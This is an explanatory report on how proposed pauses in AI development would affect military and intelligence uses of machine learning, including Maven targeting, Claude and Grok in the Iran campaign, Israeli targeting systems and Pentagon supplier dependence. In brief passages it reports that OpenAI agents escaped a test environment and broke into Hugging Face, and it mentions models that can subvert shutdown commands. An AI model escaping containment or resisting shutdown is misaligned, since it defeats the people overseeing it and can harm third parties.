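# How a pause in AI development would affect military and intelligence uses of machine learning

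## What would an AI development pause stop?

An AI development pause is a halt to developing more capable AI models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Researchers, legislators and heads of AI companies have debated the idea since 2023, mostly out of fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine learning, which is software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, to sort intelligence, propose targets, run logistics and work in computer networks. Much of this now runs on general-purpose models that companies built. Whether a pause would affect these uses depends on the kind of pause, and people who argue for or against one often have different kinds in mind.

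### Training, weights and inference

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The weights start out random. In training, a computer shows the model a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have improved the guess. After training on trillions of words, the model can write, translate and program. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. They point out that nobody sets the weights by hand or can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice.

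Developers call this long first stage pretraining. It produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much else, so they train it further, in a stage called post-training. They train it on examples of helpful answers, or let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). An agency that trains a bought model on its own reports is also doing post-training, of a kind called fine-tuning. Post-training has usually taken much less computing than pretraining, though companies have been spending more on it.

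Models that are already trained could still be used during a halt to training. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the model's weights to compute an answer and leaves them unchanged. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can keep running the model for as long as the chips last.

Using AI models and developing them overlap. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, because the model has to produce thousands of attempts before any can be reinforced. Companies also use finished models to help develop the next ones. According to Semafor, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote 80% of the company's code. A pause that allowed every use of existing models would therefore allow some development to continue.

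### Whom a pause binds, what it stops and when it ends

A company can pause on its own, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, as Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A national proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill by the American legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that advocates a halt, have drafted a full international agreement, which no government has adopted. Both the bill and the draft agreement target superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

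| | Anthropic's delay | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | One company, by its own choice | Any person or entity under US law | Member states, led by the US and China |
| What stops | Pretraining of the next model | Advanced AI development for a time; superintelligence permanently | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence |
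| What continues | Smaller research projects; use of existing models | Use of models that fall outside the permanent ban | Use of existing models; small training runs |
| When it ends | January 2027 at the earliest | When a new federal regulator has rules in place | When experts agree that alignment methods work, possibly after decades |

(Alignment is the work of getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend.)

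A company that stops alone leaves its competitors free to carry on. According to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026), American developers agree that a slowdown may become necessary, but none can risk slowing down first. The same reasoning applies to countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. These are rough guesses by advocates of a global halt, although other estimates of the gap between the United States and China are also close to six months.

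A pause could stop any of large training runs, post-training, research into better methods, chip production, and the use of AI. Anthropic has addressed only the largest item on its own list. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused parts of its frontier development (work on the most capable models of the day) after a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The draft agreement goes much further, covering training and research, tracking every new AI chip, and putting large groups of chips under inspection.

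None of the three examples stops use in general, but the bill comes closest. Its permanent ban also covers deploying systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and a new agency would monitor models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of such abilities. These provisions could in principle apply to a model already in service.

Customers can also lose access to finished models without any pause in development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls.

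The end of a pause has received less attention than its beginning. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that names the conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly regulate how a single state may leave. He separates relaxation conditions, which raise a limit by a step, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the pause to lapse can use the wait to prepare for a burst of activity. A council of experts could judge the actual risk, but governments may disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it.

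Finke recommends combining the two, with a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for going on, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to match the signatories. The fastest such project so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the data centre was running.

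### FLOP, thresholds and H100-equivalents

The usual unit for a legal limit on training is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A training run's size is the total number of these operations, and a compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds. Anyone could carry out a run below 10^22 FLOP without approval. The coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the upper threshold, so nobody could lawfully repeat that run, though the model itself would stay in use.

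The draft rules count chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The draft would forbid groups of chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs around 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real run achieves perhaps half of that, so 16 H100s together manage about 8 × 10^15. At that rate, they would take 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years, to reach the upper threshold of 10^24 operations. They would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 in about two weeks. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in a little over two days. A cap on unmonitored chips thus works mainly by making a forbidden run very slow.

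FLOP measures the computing used to train a model but is a poor guide to what the model can do. Finke argues that a cap on computing would not by itself pause AI development, even at a level below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why their draft also restricts research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather set limits by capability than by computing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants an agency to block the training or release of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he has not proposed values for those thresholds. Capability is closer to what people are worried about. However, a regulator can easily calculate the FLOP of a planned training run beforehand, but can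 measure capability only once there is a model to test.

### From the 2023 letter to December 2026

The first widely known call for a pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

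In late 2025, a second letter from the same institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence instead of a six-month pause. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence would be safe. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatures.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that governments and companies should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, Semafor reported. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web counted 1,134 signatures on the first day in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total later reached 1,224. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research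 carried out by AI systems. They left the decision about whether to slow development for later and, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, did not ask for a stop or a pause.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI was starting to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents would do. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so his plan is a slowdown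 and not a development pause as defined here, although newspapers have tended to treat the two as the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei.

On 23 September, the day Sanders introduced his bill, the Pentagon official Cameron Stanley rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. His objection is to a country stopping alone. It does not apply to an agreement that would also bind China, which Sanders had urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate.

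The two presidents announced more modest steps that week. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them only to exchanging views and communicating. Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja reported in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

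After that meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement, as he described it, limits how armed forces use AI, so both countries could comply fully and still train larger models every month.

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), in which he sets out principles for a law. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build AI safely. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the point about authoritarian states seems to apply only if America or Anthropic pauses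 while China does not. Amodei has not said whether he would welcome a pause that included everyone, and thezvi suspects he would not.

The essay also announced the delay to Anthropic's pretraining and a smaller experiment that bears on the blurred line between use and development. For 14 days after the company finishes a model that advances the frontier, its staff may use it for safety and security work but not for research meant to make the next model more capable. Amodei wants a law to set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Casar renewed his call for a ban the same evening, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). At the start of December, Anthropic had put off a training run, and the two governments that matter most had agreed to talk but had not promised a halt.

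### Losing a model, freezing it, improving it

A pause could have three outcomes for an armed force or intelligence agency. The organization could lose a model because the supplier withdraws access or a law forbids running it. It could keep the model frozen, with the same weights and the same quality of answers. Or it could continue to receive improvements, from its own post-training or from a developer the pause does not bind.

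Anthropic's delay postpones the next model but leaves existing models available. The draft agreement would freeze the most capable models at their present level, though its size limits, taken alone, would still permit small training runs. The bill would have much the same effect inside the United States, except that users would lose any models that came under its permanent ban.

How a pause would affect an intelligence analyst who relies on a model to translate intercepted messages depends on what the pause stops. If she could no longer use the model, untranslated messages would pile up the next day. If she could use it but nobody could update it, she would notice nothing for months, until the people she monitors had picked up slang that was not in the model's training data. If someone could still retrain it on the new messages, she may never notice the pause.

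## What do armed forces and intelligence agencies use machine learning for?

Armed forces use two broad kinds of machine learning, and a pause would affect them differently. Specialised models do one job, such as finding vehicles in satellite images. Developers train them on many examples of that job, and some are small enough to run on a drone. General models, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, can handle text on almost any subject, but the most capable ones need a data centre. Legislators and campaigners have mainly proposed pausing the development of general models. Many military systems contain both kinds, so the effect of a pause on a system depends on which tasks each kind performs.

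### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies collect far more data than their analysts can review. In 2022, an executive at Maxar, an American satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take around 31,000 analysts. The US government's own drones and satellites collect much more, and the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, says it has added over 200 satellites in two years.

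The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses this imagery for the Pentagon and other agencies. It uses computer vision, meaning specialised models that find objects in pictures. To train such a model, people draw boxes around thousands of known objects and label them. The trained model then draws labelled boxes on new images. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport face scanner's picture, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02% of a satellite image. The owners of those objects are also often trying to hide them.

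Officials say much more about speed than about accuracy. Whitworth reported that latency, the delay before detections appear, had improved by 80% in a year for unclassified work, but he gave no error rate. MeriTalk reported that by 2025 NGA had accredited two imagery models under its own evaluation criteria. The Department of War's inspector general has also examined how NGA took on Maven, its best-known computer-vision project, but the findings and the single recommendation in the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* are secret.

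In one set of test results that became public, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other landscapes. These tests predate the 2026 war with Iran, and newer models may well be better.

Even a good detection model can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a model examines 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It detects 90 of the launchers but also mistakes 1% of the other vehicles, or 999, for launchers. Only 90 of its 1,089 detections, about one in twelve, are real launchers. An analyst has to throw out the rest, but this is still far less work than looking at all 100,000 vehicles. Whitworth wants several kinds of source to agree before his agency calls an identification positive.

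The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) releases some products without any human check. According to ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel*, the agency now routinely generates intelligence with AI and puts a standard label on anything that "has not been touched by human hands".

Intercepted calls and messages can pass through several models in sequence. A speech-recognition model turns a call into text, a translation model puts the text into English, and another model scores it for relevance so that analysts can read the highest-scoring messages first. A general language model can do the last two steps at once and also write a summary. Errors accumulate across the steps. If each of the three steps handled 90% of calls correctly, and the errors were independent, only 73% would come through without an error. The most serious mistake is to rank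 an important message at the bottom, which is also the hardest to notice because nobody reads the messages there. Outsiders know roughly how these systems work, but they can't tell how accurate they are because signals-intelligence agencies keep their error rates secret.

### How a target moves through Maven

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video for objects. Before then, five people might watch one screen all day and still miss a lot, according to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Jon Bateman's interview with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project. Maven now includes a range of detection models and the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines their results on a map. It had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). *More than 100K personnel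 use Maven Smart System* (Harper 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September.

The process starts with sensors. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system, including satellite and drone images, radar and intercepted signals.

Specialised models examine the images first. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes models that look for missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships in ordinary images and in radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud. After a satellite passes over, the detections appear on the whole staff's screens, including those of the artillery's intelligence officer and the imagery analysts. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and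 no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

Palantir's software then merges the detections with the other reports. This is largely data engineering, such as converting file formats and matching places and times. A halt to training larger models would hardly affect it. This merging may account for much of Maven's value. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, said that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

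Staff can then ask language models questions in ordinary English, or have them summarise intelligence reports and suggest possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An unnamed NGA official estimated to her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, targeting is 50 times faster, and freezing the language model would preserve all of that gain, while losing it would leave the tenfold gain from computer vision.

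A recommendation algorithm then proposes which aircraft or launcher should make the strike, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The algorithm appears to be a specialised tool, although language models can also suggest options at this stage.

A person makes the final decision on a strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval and later stores the damage assessment. Maven is therefore a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks options for a person to choose from. The faster it produces recommendations, the less time people have to check each one. Whitworth has said that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate, twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each one.

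For her study, Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors. She found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The exercises used practice targets, and the study does not report how often target identifications were wrong. Tech Brew has since applied the same numbers to the war in Iran, where the staffing is not public.

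Soldiers also told Probasco that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, until the developers adjusted it. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2022, when American staff in Europe used Maven to find Russian tanks in Ukraine. The models had not been adapted to snow, and Manson says the team had to gather new satellite images and get companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. So detection models need regular retraining even if nobody wants to make them more capable in general. A pause that covered small training runs would stop this retraining, while one that covered only frontier models would allow it.

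A correct detection can still lead to the wrong people being killed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. People decided that it was a threat, and the ground commander called in a strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two farm labourers on their way home from work and tore off the arm of a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

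Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. He found increased civilian harm and no evidence that Maven had reduced it, which counts against the claim that early Maven made strikes more precise. But the number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so he cannot separate its effect from those of other changes in the campaign or establish that it caused the additional deaths.

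### Claude in Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's breakdown, which includes more than 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence targets.

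Officials have confirmed that the campaign used Maven, and Stanley credited it with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. According to RTÉ, he also said humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

There is good evidence that the military also used language models heavily. These models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that peak daily use of Maven rose by 4,425% during the campaign and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens. A civilian who has a model write code all day might use 250,000 tokens, so 20 billion is as much as 80,000 such people would use. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what staff were doing with the models.

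Claude's role is less certain. Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified networks, and CSIS says that Claude had powered Maven's language tools up to then. The best-known claim, which OODA Loop relays, is that Maven and Claude found and prioritised 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It comes from a press report that cites three unnamed people, but *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) later repeated it as fact. In the first days of the war, The Soufan Center (2026) called it "highly likely" that analysts had used Claude, because Maven includes Palantir's tool for language models, which is a reasonable inference but not independent confirmation.

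Manson has reported separately that Central Command used both Maven and Claude. By her account, language models were speeding up the steps leading to a decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Klare describes users generating lists of a given kind of target, such as missile batteries, and ranking them by importance. These accounts would fit a division of labour in which specialised models find objects, Claude sorts and summarises, and officers approve.

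A senior Pentagon official has since credited a different model, Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping in 2,000 strikes in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. Both accounts can be true if different staffs used different models. Nobody outside the government can say how many targets a language model first proposed and how many were already on a list before the war.

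Comparisons with earlier wars also differ widely. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison separates the effect of AI from the effect of the number of aircraft and missiles available. Al-Monitor (2026) asked the Pentagon and Palantir how well Maven had performed in Iran, and both declined to comment.

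The campaign's worst known error came on the first day, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it as part of the base. According to Klare's account of a preliminary Central Command assessment, the school was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Better image recognition would not necessarily have helped, because the building was where the map showed it, and the missing information was that it had become a school.

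Critics worry about automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. Language models add to the worry because their errors can be fluently written. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The models had to answer from memory, which is harder than summarising a report the user has supplied, so the benchmark is a poor guide to Claude's error rate in Maven.

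### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel has used machine learning to identify individuals as well as objects. Its Gospel system recommended buildings to strike in Gaza, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy tracked the people Lavender had marked. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that none of the three is a foundation model (their term for a general-purpose model). A pause on frontier models would have left all three in operation.

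A former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. That is more than 700 times as many, but the figure counts all recommended targets, whether or not they were correct. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) write in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that the systems allow highly precise targeting, while Khlaaf and colleagues call the predictions error-prone and link them to the high civilian death toll. These judgements may partly concern different things, since a bomb can land exactly where the officer intended and still kill someone the software wrongly marked as a militant. Personal data such as phone records can make this mistake more likely, because civilians may have contacts and habits that resemble those of fighters. Bateman also suggests that the systems produced targets faster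 than the army could responsibly review them.

Ukraine's best-documented use of machine learning is data integration. Its forces used MetaConstellation, a Palantir product, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence. Mishra and colleagues credit it with locating Russian troops for long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. In 2022, the Americans running Maven also gave Ukraine what they called "points of information", a term they chose because it fell short of the legal definition of a target. Ukraine sometimes responded within seconds of an American detection.

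Some Ukrainian drones use machine learning to navigate when radio jamming cuts the link to their pilot, often in the last stretch before the target. A small vision model on board can then keep the target in the camera's view and steer towards it. The model has to run on a cheap chip without a connection, so it can't be a large model like Claude. Manson estimates that Russia and Ukraine may each produce four million drones this year. Only some will carry such software, and there is no reliable count of how many do or how often they hit their targets.

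Recognising a target without a pilot's help is harder than following one the pilot has already chosen. The US Navy and its partners tested two autonomous weapons, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and a jet ski called Whiplash. American developers also tried to put Maven's algorithms on drones for use in the Pacific. The models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but the effort partly failed because the algorithms came late and were hard to fit into different drones, and because of disputes between companies and officials. A frontier model would not have solved most of these problems.

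Evidence on China is much weaker. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. The Cipher Brief reported a finding by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, that DeepSeek has become part of the Chinese army's effort to modernise its healthcare. The first example is academic research, and the second is more about healthcare than combat.

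Outside analysts often use the tenders and contract notices that Chinese military units publish. A tender shows what a unit asked for, and a contract notice shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither proves that the supplier delivered a working system or that troops use it. The most sensitive purchases may never appear in these records. Analysts can also overcount military uses of AI if they include every tender that mentions a model such as DeepSeek, since an institute might only be buying a chatbot for its library. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies, so the absence of a contract doesn't prove that the state lacks access to a company's technology.

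### Logistics

In predictive maintenance, a model uses sensor readings, hours of use and records of past breakdowns to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it breaks. Supply forecasting models similarly use past consumption and planned operations to estimate demand for fuel, ammunition or spare parts. Both tasks use specialised models, often simple statistical ones. Errors in maintenance predictions can lead mechanics to replace working parts or to miss failures that ground an aircraft.

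Military logistics used AI long before language models existed. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s and used from the 1990s, helped planners arrange the transport of people and supplies. Today the difficulty is mostly with data. Stanley noted in September 2026 that US forces had struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply-chain data from early production through procurement to the front. Without that connection, it cannot forecast what a war of 90 or 180 days would consume.

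He is trying to close the gap partly with Maven, which had replaced "six, eight, ten" data systems by September, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Maven is part of a wider effort to connect the armed forces' command systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that effort and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. The audit did not measure the accuracy of any forecasting model. There are few public figures on how many breakdowns predictive maintenance prevents, and a claimed saving means little without a comparison group of vehicles serviced on the usual schedule.

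### Cyber operations

In cyber defence, specialised models have long scanned logs of network activity and flagged anything unusual for an analyst to investigate. General models can also look for flaws in source code, suggest repairs and write programs that exploit the flaws. This makes them useful for attack as well as defence, as OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face.

Military cyber units disclose very little about the models they use. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that Claude is good at writing code and that OpenAI's coding tool is improving, which suggests his department is at least considering such tools. CSIS notes that AI agents could help write and test Maven's software, but that neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed that they do. Claims about how well armed forces' cyber models work are therefore largely guesses based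 on how the civilian versions perform.

Using general models also creates new targets for hackers. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks that recover a model's training data by asking it many carefully chosen questions, without access to its weights. An agency that had fine-tuned a model on secret reports would risk leaking them through the model's answers. A pause in development would not remove this weakness, because it affects models already in use.

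### Office work

More people use machine learning for office work than for anything else. GenAI.mil is a Pentagon platform that gives staff access to commercial frontier models. According to MeriTalk, Stanley said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people were using it each week, compared with about 80,000 who had used any AI across the department before. Staff enter a question or document and get back a draft, summary or code, which they can edit or ignore. One pilot project is trying to speed up contracting. In Maven, a language model helps staff look up the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, a notoriously slow process.

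The number of people using AI does not measure the value of their work with it. In June 2026 the Pentagon claimed a 1,775% increase in AI use, but fewer than half of its employees were using the technology and the quality of the results was unproven (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that targeting gets most of the media attention and that the spread of AI through everyday military systems deserves more. Office uses of AI rely almost entirely on general models, so staff would notice immediately if they lost access to them.

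| Task | Type of model | Country example | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | Specialised | US (Maven) | Strong that it is in use; weak on accuracy, with one older public test |
| Translating and sorting intercepts | Either | US | Weak; agencies keep performance secret |
| Merging battlefield data | Mostly ordinary software | US (Maven), Ukraine (MetaConstellation) | Strong on use; moderate on time saved |
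| Summarising reports and ranking targets | General | US (Claude in Epic Fury) | Moderate on use; weak on how much it mattered |
| Recommending people and buildings to strike | Specialised | Israel (Lavender, Gospel) | Strong on use; disputed on accuracy |
| Guiding drones | Specialised, on board | Ukraine | Moderate on use; weak on numbers and hit rates |
| Generating military simulations | General | China (DeepSeek) | Moderate for research; weak for fielded systems |
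| Predicting breakdowns and supply needs | Specialised | US | Weak on results; officials admit gaps in the data |
| Cyber attack and defence | Both | US | Weak; mostly inference from civilian models |
| Office work | General | US (GenAI.mil) | Moderate on number of users, from official claims; weak on quality |

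## How far do these uses depend on models built by companies?

The Pentagon relies on companies for its general-purpose models, but it depends less on any single company. In 2026 it stopped using Anthropic, which had been the only supplier of a frontier model on its classified networks, and moved the work to competitors in seven or eight months. The dispute behind that move is the best evidence of how much an armed force needs its suppliers and what a company still controls after handing over a model.

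### From the chip to the officer's screen

Suppose an intelligence officer uses Maven to summarise last night's reports. Palantir's software finds the reports she is allowed to read and passes them, with her request, to a language model adapted for military work. The model runs on chips in a data centre, often one owned by a cloud company, and technicians with security clearances maintain it. Some parts of this system would be much harder to replace than others.

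| Layer | Who supplies the Pentagon | How quickly it could change supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia | Years for a large stock; installed chips keep working |
| Cloud services | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google | Months if the new company has approved data centres; otherwise years |
| Base model | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX; formerly Anthropic | Seven or eight months in 2026 |
| Adaptation to military data | Developers, contractors and the armed forces | Weeks to months, again for each new base model |
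| Integration software | Palantir, for Maven | Probably years |
| Updates | The developer of the base model | Only by moving to another developer's model |
| Support staff | Developers, cloud companies, contractors | Months, or longer if the staff need clearances |

Only the figure for the base model comes from an actual change of supplier. The others are rough estimates.

Chips would probably take the longest to replace, because few companies design chips that are fast enough for frontier models, and most of those companies use the same Taiwanese factories. The effects of a shortage would be delayed, however, because a force could keep using the chips it had already installed without the makers' permission. If it could not buy more, it would first be unable to add computing capacity, and only later unable to replace worn-out machines.

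Engineers commonly adapt a model to military data either by fine-tuning it or by leaving its weights alone and having software look up relevant documents and add them to each question. The document library can be reused unchanged with a new model, but fine-tuning has to be repeated because the adjusted weights work only in the model they were trained for. The government owns the data whichever company supplies the model. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told the armed services to deliver catalogues of their data to its chief AI office within 30 days, which should make the next model easier to adapt.

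Replacing Palantir in Maven would be harder than replacing the language model. Anyone who took over from Palantir would have to rebuild Maven's connections to dozens of data sources, with all their formats and access rules. Changing the model is a smaller job, since officers can keep the same screens. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), the strategy calls for modular interfaces that would let the department replace components without help from the main contractor.

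A company new to classified work also needs security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in less than half that time because the replacements were large companies that were already working with the department.

Some staff would miss these models more than others. In GenAI.mil's first five months, 1.3 million people used it and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to TAG24's *Pentagon snubs Anthropic as it secures classified AI deals with tech giants*. That is an average of between 8 and 75 prompts per person. The average user could probably have managed without it, but a targeting officer who had reorganised her work around Maven could not.

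### How a model reaches a classified network

People who use Claude or ChatGPT at home send their questions over the internet to computers that the developer controls. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, so the developer has to send in a copy of the model. International Business Times UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* names two such American networks, SIPRNet for classified information and JWICS for top-secret material.

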